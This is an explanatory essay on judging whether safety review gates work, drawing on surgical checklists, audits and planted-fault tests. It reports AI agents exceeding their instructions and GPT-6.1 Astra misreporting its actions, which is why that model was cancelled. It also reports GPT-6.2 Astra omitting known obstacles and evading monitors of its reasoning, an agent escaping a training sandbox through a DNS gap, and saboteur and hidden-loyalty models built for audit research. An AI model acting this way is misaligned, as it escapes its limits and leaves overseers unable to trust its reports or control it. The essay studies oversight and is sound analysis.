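Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the White House on AI, has defended laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices but don't dictate what those practices should be. On this view, nobody yet knows enough about the risks to write good technical standards, and a legislature would be slow to correct bad ones. The history of Anthropic's policy supports him. In 2023, the company's experts set testing schedules and thresholds that they found unworkable within a year or two. If California had put the same numbers into law, companies' testers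 might still be spending time on them.

Ball does not think companies should be left to check themselves, either. In 2025 he proposed that governments authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could volunteer for certification in return for protection from some lawsuits over what their customers do. The weakness, as in Gujarat, is that if developers chose and paid their certifiers, the most lenient certifier would attract the most business, unless the government checked the certifiers' work and withdrew licences from the bad ones.

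But a law can control who does the checking without changing technical standards. The experiment in Gujarat kept the same pollution limits but changed who picked the auditor, who paid and who checked the readings. Those changes made auditors report more honestly and plants pollute less. For frontier AI, a public body could choose the evaluator, pay it from a levy on the companies, and guarantee the evaluator's right to publish its conclusions with secrets removed. It could also require the evaluation to finish before the company makes its decision.

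Such a law would be hard to put into practice. Gujarat had more than thirty audit firms to choose from in each year of the experiment, but very few organisations can assess a frontier model, and they tend to know the people they would be checking. Choosing at random from so few evaluators gives less protection. Evaluators assigned to a different company every year would also keep losing the knowledge that made METR's later reviews better than its first. The body could instead keep each evaluator at the same company for several years and send a second one, without notice, to repeat part of the work.

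## Measuring whether a gate stops anything

An excellent gate and a useless one can have the same pass rate, which is the share of submissions that get through. The pass rate is easy to count, and auditors and boards often look at it first when they want to know whether a gate works.

### What a pass rate can hide

Let *s* be the share of submissions that are safe, *f* the share of safe ones that the gate wrongly stops, and *m* the share of unsafe ones that it misses. Then

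pass rate = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*m*

The first term covers the safe submissions that pass, and the second covers the unsafe ones that pass. Suppose the gate never stops safe work (*f* = 0) and 95 per cent of submissions pass. That pass rate is possible if 95 per cent of submissions were safe and the gate caught all the others (*s* = 0.95, *m* = 0), but also if only 75 per cent were safe and the gate missed four-fifths of the rest (*s* = 0.75, *m* = 0.8). In the second case, 20 of every 95 submissions that passed were unsafe.

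A gate that stopped one submission in twenty at random would have a pass rate of 95 per cent, however many submissions were unsafe. It would delay many releases and have many refusals on record, but it would be no more likely to stop an unsafe submission than a safe one.

Counting passes for longer makes the pass rate more precise but still leaves three unknowns. A pass rate of 100 per cent is a little more informative. If a board rejects nothing all year, as the FCA found at some financial firms, either every change it saw was safe or it missed every unsafe one.

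### When teams prepare for the gate

A gate that deters unsafe submissions can have the same pass rate as one that misses most of them. People who run a gate with a high pass rate can therefore claim that it works by deterrence, because teams expect a reviewer to find their mistakes and fix them beforehand. Suppose a fifth of releases would be unsafe without a gate. At one company, the gate catches 90 per cent of unsafe releases, so teams prepare carefully and only 2 per cent of what they submit is unsafe. At another, the gate catches 10 per cent, nobody prepares, and a fifth of submissions are still unsafe. The pass rate is about 98 per cent at both companies, but 0.2 per cent of the releases that pass are unsafe at the first and 18 per cent at the second.

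The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests for secret surveillance, approved more than 99 per cent of applications. In 2013 its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, explained that this figure covered only final applications and that "many applications are altered prior to final submission or even withheld", as The Daily Dot reported. The court then counted the changes for three months and found that 24.4 per cent of submissions had changed substantively because of its questions or actions, according to Lawfare.

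The count is good evidence that the court did more than the approval rate suggested. But the court produced the count itself while defending its record, and Walton (2013) told senators that it "can be a judgment call" whether a change was "substantial" and whether the court alone had caused it.

An organisation can check a claim that a gate deters bad releases by looking at earlier drafts. If the dosing engineers corrected the rounding of children's doses because a review was coming, the history of their code should show the correction shortly before the review. The organisation can also find out what the gate would catch if a bad release arrived. A gate may deter people on reputation alone for a while, as a broken speed camera does, but teams will probably stop preparing once they learn that reviewers miss most faults.

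### The surgical safety checklist

In surgery, researchers can judge a gate by what happens to patients instead of by its pass rate. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for operations. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room, confirming, for example, that they have the right patient and have given any antibiotics on time. The checklist is a self-cleared gate, because the people who want to start the operation decide whether they have completed the checks.

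Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share with complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. Staff carried out all six of the basic safety steps that the researchers tracked for 34.2 per cent of patients before the checklist, and still only 56.7 per cent afterwards.

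Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist. Ontario's health ministry made hospitals publish how often they used it, which gave Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues a much larger sample for *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014). At 101 hospitals, they compared more than 100,000 operations from a three-month period before adoption with a similar number from a three-month period afterwards, leaving out the three months on either side of the change. The risk of death fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

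The Ontario data fit anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, which rules out an improvement as large as the first study's but not a smaller one. If the observed fall was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would easily justify a few minutes of checking.

### Why the two studies disagree

The Ontario teams may have recorded the checklist more often than they used it properly. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such figures in an editorial summarised in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues point to a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39 per cent of operations and the odds of death fell only for those patients. But the researchers thought differences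 between patients explained much of this result. For example, staff may be more likely to skip checks in an emergency, when patients are already in more danger.

Alternatively, the first study may have made the checklist look better than it is. The staff knew researchers were studying them, which can temporarily improve people's work. Each hospital had a local leader for the project, and the study had no comparison group to show what would have happened without the checklist. Later reports of success may be unrepresentative, since hospitals that improve are more likely to publish. Even in Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five such results among 101 hospitals.

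Training may also matter. Several studies that found large benefits combined a checklist with extensive team training, which Ontario did not require. However, 97 of the 101 hospitals had some kind of special programme to introduce the checklist, so poor training is a convincing explanation only if those programmes included little training.

The patients were also different. About 61 per cent of the Ontario operations were day surgery, compared with about 10 per cent in the first study, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. Haynes and colleagues found that deaths at their four hospitals in richer countries fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance. The two studies therefore disagree less about deaths than their headline results suggest. Their results on complications are harder to reconcile, because complications fell clearly at those four hospitals too, although Ontario's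 administrative records may have missed some.

All of these explanations could be partly true. How much each one matters can't be determined from the hospitals' own figures, because a hospital where every team stops and talks could report the same 98 per cent as one where a nurse ticks the boxes.

### What staff record and what they do

Observers have since found that compliance records can differ greatly from what teams do. Facey, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, watched 51 operations at a large Ontario teaching hospital between 2017 and 2019. Nurses often ticked every box on the compliance form before the surgeon had made a cut. The nurses agreed that teams never held the final debriefing, but the form always recorded one.

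The nurses had understandable reasons. The hospital wanted complete charts for every patient, and an empty box could lead to an error notice weeks later, sometimes sent to a nurse who hadn't been in the room. They could tick "no", but most didn't consider that realistic. Asking a surgeon whether the team had finished the checklist could also start an argument. This was one hospital, several years after Ontario adopted the checklist, so it can't show what happened in 2010. But it shows how a hospital can report nearly perfect compliance without anyone setting out to mislead the public.

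*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared the records of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen with video and sound from the operating room. The records showed that staff had completed 89 per cent of the checklist items, but the recordings showed 47 per cent. Teams took a median of 42 seconds to go through the eight items due before the first cut, or about five seconds per item.

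The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have silently checked some of the others. But the checklist is meant to make people talk to one another. These staff also knew about the cameras, so they may have been more careful than usual. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, found a similar problem on a larger scale. Colorado hospitals had called the checklist standard practice, but 854 direct observations at ten of them showed that teams often did not follow it fully.

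### Planting faults

Watching people work is expensive, and a reviewer can look attentive and still miss a fault. A more direct test is to send known faults through the gate and count how many it catches. This measures *m*, the share of unsafe work that the gate misses, and the result doesn't depend on how well teams prepare their real submissions. Anthropic's experiment on approving an agent's commands used this method by giving every tester one command that they should have stopped.

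Suppose the dosing company's safety department secretly submits 20 faulty changes over a year, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a hospital. Reviewers catch four. The best estimate is that the gate catches 20 per cent of such faults, but with only 20 changes, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 44 per cent.

If the gate never stops safe work, the share of submissions it stops is (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*). With a pass rate of 95 per cent and a catch rate of 20 per cent, the unsafe share of real submissions, 1 − *s*, is 0.05/0.2, or a quarter. This is the worse of the two gates that could not be distinguished by pass rate alone. The estimate is very uncertain, because the two ends of the interval for the catch rate give unsafe shares of 11 and 87 per cent. Twenty planted faults are therefore enough to conclude that the gate misses more than half of such faults, but not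 to work out how many bad releases have gone out. If reviewers caught 40 of 200 planted faults, the interval for the catch rate would narrow to about 15 to 26 per cent.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, carried out a real test of almost the same size. It invented 20 people and applied for subsidised health insurance for them. Bagdoyan (2025) told Congress in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* that 18 of them still had cover in September 2025, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month in subsidies. In an earlier round, all four fictitious applicants got cover, even though the GAO never sent the documents that the insurance marketplace had requested for some of them. The results show that some false applications get through, but the GAO warned that they can't be generalised to all enrolled people, so they don't measure how many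 real applicants are dishonest.

Software teams can plant faults with much less effort. In mutation testing, a program makes small artificial errors in the code and checks whether the automated tests detect them. For example, it could change how the dosing software rounds doses for patients under 20 kilograms. If all 400 test prescriptions still passed, the engineers would know that they needed more children's prescriptions. In *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, Petrović and Ivanković (2021) evaluated Google's system on almost 17 million artificial faults in 760,000 code changes, and showed engineers about 2 million of those faults during code review. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) points out that mutation testing is worthwhile only if tests that catch the artificial faults also catch real ones.

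### Who plants the faults

A gated team that runs its own planted-fault tests can make them easy, even without meaning to. Undercover testers for the US Transportation Security Administration try to carry fake bombs and other threats past airport screeners. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) examined a programme in which airport staff ran some of these tests and headquarters staff ran others, using the same scenarios.

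At passenger checkpoints, screeners caught more of the threats planted by their own airport's staff than of those planted by other testers. The gap exceeded the TSA's limit for reliable results in each of three six-month periods. At one airport, the official in charge of the local tests stood at the checkpoint during the tests. At another, a screener said that staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. The airport teams also had to gather many of the materials for the fake threats themselves, so some threats may have been easier to spot. In an earlier GAO review, an outside contractor's tests had similarly suggested that the TSA's own tests overstated screeners' performance.

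Disguising a test is difficult but possible. From 2015 to 2018, a forensic laboratory in Houston mixed 973 samples with known answers into its ordinary casework. Analysts recognised only 51 of them as tests, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019). The laboratory's quality division prepared the samples, so the analysts did not control the test.

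Finding a weakness also doesn't help if nobody fixes it. Starting in 2015, TSA inspectors submitted nine security vulnerabilities to a new process for resolving them. By September 2018, the process had formally resolved none of them.

### Planting faults in AI models

An AI company can test its safety gate by training a model to misbehave and checking whether its auditors notice. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at Anthropic. Researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated system tested all five. A researcher who helps with Anthropic's real audits had two hours to decide which were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

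Including harmless models was important because an auditor who rejected every model would also have caught all three saboteurs. The human researcher was also important because the automated system's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The system had found clear evidence against the other two, but it went unnoticed among thousands of transcripts until the researcher read the most suspicious ones.

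Three models is a small sample. An audit that caught only 37 per cent of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 5 per cent of the time. The auditor also knew he was looking for saboteurs, and Anthropic had not trained the models to hide what they were doing. The result is good evidence that Anthropic's audit can catch open sabotage, but little evidence that it would catch a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

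Hidden faults are harder to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool.

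The catch rate depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all if those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A company could therefore report a high or low catch rate for the same audit by choosing how to plant the faults. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might have done better.

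### Other signs, and how to fake them

An organisation that cannot plant faults can look for indirect signs that a gate is affecting its work. Teams can manipulate any of these signs, especially once they know that someone is counting them.

| Sign | What it suggests | How a team could fake or hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers demand changes | They are reading the work and can influence it | Leave in an obvious mistake for them to correct |
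| The gate delays releases | People will miss a date to fix a problem | Set an early official date that nobody expects to meet |
| Teams withdraw work before review | They expect reviewers to refuse bad work | Enter hopeless projects and then withdraw them |
| Reviews take a reasonable time | Reviewers had time to understand the evidence | Leave the file open on a screen |
| The conclusion comes before the evidence | The gate is a ritual | Put a later date on the form |

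Some of these signs are better evidence that a gate is failing than that it works. Ten minutes is too short for anyone to properly read a 972-page memo, but a long review proves little. A delay may only mean that the reviewers have a long queue, so it is better to count the days the team spent fixing problems the reviewers found.

Approval recorded before a check is complete is probably the hardest sign to explain away. The Ontario nurses recorded safety checks before the team could have done them. At TSB, the supplier wrote that it was comfortable with the new system's performance before the tests had ended. A computer can record such times automatically, which makes them harder to alter than a handwritten date. But a rule against early ticks would not have led to more debriefings at the Ontario hospital, because nurses could have ticked the same boxes later.

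### What outsiders can work out about AI companies

Outsiders can't calculate a meaningful pass rate for an AI company. Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, so counting the cards would give a pass rate of nearly 100 per cent even if the company had rejected half of its models.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives a little more information, because it disclosed an unreleased model known as Model 2. The model scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), could only guess why Anthropic had kept it back. It might be too dangerous to release, or a specialised tool the company never meant to sell. Without knowing the reason, readers cannot tell whether a gate stopped it.

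Outsiders can count some of the changes reviewers demanded. METR's reviews list problems in Anthropic's risk reports and note which the company fixed. These fixes mostly change the argument, though, and a company can improve a report without making the model safer. Outsiders would also need a list of the changes reviewers demanded in the model, its safeguards or the terms of its release.

Outsiders can rarely measure delay, because they don't know when a company planned to release a model. OpenAI did disclose a two-week training pause, but a company has more reason to announce a delay that makes it look careful than one that makes it look disorganised. Outsiders also usually can't see work that was withdrawn before review.

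The time some outside testers spent with a model is public, such as Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra, but the time internal advisers spent usually isn't, though their recommendation matters more. Publication dates show whether an outside review came out before or after a release, but not when the executives decided or which results they had seen by then.

Planted faults are the most promising measure for outsiders, because a company can publish a catch rate without revealing its release plans. Anthropic has published the result for its three saboteurs. A company could make such figures more useful by letting an outside evaluator plant the faults, include some that the models try to hide, and report every attempt. It would also have to keep the evaluator's models secret from its auditors and out of its training data, or the next test would be easier.

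## Self-run gates that held

A cancelled release is better evidence about a company's safety gate than a pass rate, because the company gives up something it meant to sell. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after the model did badly in OpenAI's own safety tests. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, although that model also had a new fault in how honestly it reported its work.

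### Two pauses and a cancellation

OpenAI had been slowing down since its models broke into Hugging Face in July. In August it said that early test results for GPT-6 Astra were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", according to an article on the website of US Rep. Lieu's office. It slowed the model's development and delayed its release until it had stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra six days later.

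The new safeguards did not stop every escape. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), described one on 20 September. An agent looking up information in a closed training environment found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI permanently abandoned the training run, even though it already penalised such escapes, and planned to start a new one with more alignment training.

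On 25 September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, for the second time in three months. Hours earlier it had disclosed that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI set this condition itself and would also decide when it had been met.

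The cancellation came three days later. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that people had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its actions, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, and Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that it would go beyond a request without checking back for directions.

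The two faults are worse together than apart. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a database and it deletes some old records without permission. If the agent tells her, she can restore the records from a backup that afternoon, but if it says it only moved them, she may not find out until the backup is gone.

Most outlets wrote that OpenAI had cancelled the model, but *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay. Both descriptions are fair, because OpenAI dropped this version but said it would build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model. The gate counts as constraining because it changed what OpenAI released and when.

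### Did GPT-6.2 Astra face the same bar?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the model's system card, which compares it with GPT-6 Astra.

| | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Cancelled | Released |
| Staying within its authorised scope | Worse than its predecessor | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests of agents' work, which probably cover this |
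| Reporting on its work | Worse than its predecessor | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles it knew about |
| Main public evidence | Statements to the press | A system card |

An agent omits a known obstacle if, for example, it can't open three of the twenty files it was asked to check and reports only that it found no errors. This may well be less serious than lying about a deletion. OpenAI could also have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it got worse in two ways, and accepted GPT-6.2 Astra because it got worse in only one. Either explanation would be consistent with an unchanged standard, but OpenAI could equally have lowered its standard after cancelling one release. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the pass mark and GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, and the press accounts include neither.

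The similar scores are also less reassuring than they look, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argued that tests become more misleading as models improve, so a model that only matches its predecessor's scores is probably worse at what the tests are meant to measure. The stakes were also higher, because this was the first model OpenAI released that it rated High for AI self-improvement. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed these weaknesses in the card's opening summary.

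OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing the results of the cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on the two evaluations next to those of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It would have to run the same version of each test on all three. Publishing the results would do little commercial harm, since nobody can buy GPT-6.1 Astra, and outsiders, who now know only that OpenAI considered some score too low, would see what that score was.

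The cancellation covered only one model in the 6.1 generation. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card for GPT-6.1 Terra. The addendum appears between two updates from October, which suggests that OpenAI published it that month. Terra may have been different enough to avoid Astra's faults, but the shared version number is little evidence either way.

### Why OpenAI may have stopped

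The simplest explanation for why OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1 is that the gate worked. OpenAI's researchers found and raised specific faults before the launch, and the company cancelled the model in response. It did this the day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to lose a new product. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) answered the suspicion that OpenAI had staged the cancellation for publicity by noting that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe AI.

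OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. It had just disclosed the incidents on government websites, members of Congress were calling for new controls, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. A model that lied about its actions and then caused another incident in October would have badly damaged the company. But not all the pressure was for tighter controls, since President Trump had said days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

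Cancelling may also have cost OpenAI fairly little money. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and OpenAI had released two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. Customers waited 47 days longer for the next Astra model if OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-6.1 Astra on 1 October, or 17 days longer if it had meant to launch on 31 October. The training pauses did not interrupt sales either, because ChatGPT kept running. They did have other costs, and experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the Hugging Face break-in alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

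These explanations are compatible. Public anger meant that OpenAI would bear a larger share of any harm, and a recent launch made a delay less damaging to the company. The gate may have worked that September because both conditions were present, so it might not work in a year with less public anger and no other recent launch.

One cancellation under scrutiny is only weak evidence that a gate works regardless of scrutiny. Suppose someone thinks a gate is equally likely to be of this kind or of a kind that works only under scrutiny. If the first kind had an 80 per cent chance of stopping GPT-6.1 Astra, and the second kind had a 60 per cent chance given all the attention, the cancellation should raise their confidence in the first kind only from 50 to 57 per cent. If OpenAI had cancelled the same model in a quiet month, when the second kind would have had only a 10 per cent chance of stopping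 it, their confidence should have risen to 89 per cent.

### The experts' reactions

Outside experts mostly approved of the decision but disliked that OpenAI had made it alone. Jackson wrote that it was "incredibly worrying" for a private company to make this decision, and pointed out that rivals might take advantage of any delay. He wanted governments to assess models and decide which ones companies could release.

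In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone was debating the halt, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step. He thought slowing down was beside the point and wanted enforceable rules led by governments.

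Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford asked for independent oversight. He also said that when a test reveals a fault in a model, training the model to do better on that test may leave the underlying problem in place. This applies directly to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the company needs evidence that the improvement holds outside the test.

After a model designed to work for long periods misbehaved, OpenAI paused its use inside the company, built new tests from the incidents and rebuilt the safeguards. OpenAI reported that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. That is encouraging, but the company was judging its own repair and would notice only misbehaviour that its monitoring caught.

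### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's most useful example is its release of Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. Its policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make biological, chemical or similar weapons. Anthropic had not confirmed that the model had reached this threshold, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model.

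The evidence was ambiguous. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic thought this was close enough to a worrying result to act. It added classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones, and tightened security for the model's weights. It called the step provisional and said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed the model did not need them.

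The gate held because Anthropic had to show that the model was below the threshold, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to show that Challenger was unsafe to launch. OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 was similar to Anthropic's.

This gate changed the form of the release but did not stop it. Anthropic had been preparing the safeguards for some time, so it could launch the model and apply them on the same day. It had also loosened the security requirement eight days earlier. The classifiers were still a constraint, because they used computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions about biology.

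Anthropic was much less willing to accept the same logic when it might mean pausing for years, and it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It did accept lesser constraints later that year. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by 2 September the company had disclosed a temporary pause in some of its advanced training because of concerns about rogue agents.

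### Research on industries that regulate themselves

Two AI companies are too few to show when self-regulation works. Researchers have studied far more firms in the chemical industry, where companies have promised to police themselves since the 1980s.

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984, the main American chemical trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to follow codes of practice on pollution, safety and relations with their neighbours. During the programme's first decade, the association neither required outside audits nor expelled members who ignored the codes.

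Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that American chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made firms improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that such programmes struggle without explicit penalties, because some firms join for the reputation and leave the effort to others.

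The emissions figures came from the plants themselves, and members may have differed from non-members in ways the study did not measure. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), finding that members' plants polluted about 16 per cent more than comparable plants. Their companion study found that the programme reduced industrial accidents by roughly two-thirds. One likely reason for the difference is that the firms bore more of the harm from accidents. An explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its own equipment, while the neighbours breathe most of the pollution.

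In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied the effect of regulators on American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of the sites had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency under a policy that reduced penalties for firms that promised to police themselves. Short and Toffel examined which of these sites kept the promise.

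Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Sites that had volunteered without an explicit threat of penalties were also more likely to follow through, perhaps because a firm that acts only to escape a penalty stops once the threat has passed. Sites with a poor compliance record were less likely to do so. The study is observational, since nobody assigned inspections at random, but it covers a decade of behaviour.

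These results fit what happened at OpenAI, except that inspectors return year after year, whereas reporters and legislators may lose interest in a few months. If close scrutiny helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra, a regulator that keeps watching when there is no scandal could make such decisions more likely. The finding about poor records also suggests that self-run gates are least reliable at the companies that most need them.

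### What the successful cases share

The AI cases are one cancelled release, one delayed release, a few pauses in training or internal use, and one model released with stricter safeguards although its developer was not sure it needed them. They all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and most date from the summer and early autumn of 2026.

In each case the company could stop without serious harm to its business, because it had other models to sell, a successor on the way, or safeguards nearly ready. It also had a specific reason to stop that was hard to explain away, such as a break-in, a worse score than the previous model's, or being unable to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Google's error budgets also provide a reason that is hard to explain away, because the team agrees beforehand what result will stop its releases. None of the companies had to give up its best product for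 a year while a rival overtook it, so nobody knows whether one of these gates would hold in that situation.

The full list is probably longer, because companies have little reason to announce that a model failed. OpenAI confirmed this cancellation only after a newspaper reported it. A gate that held once also may not hold again. TSB postponed its move to a new computer system, then went ahead before the system was ready.
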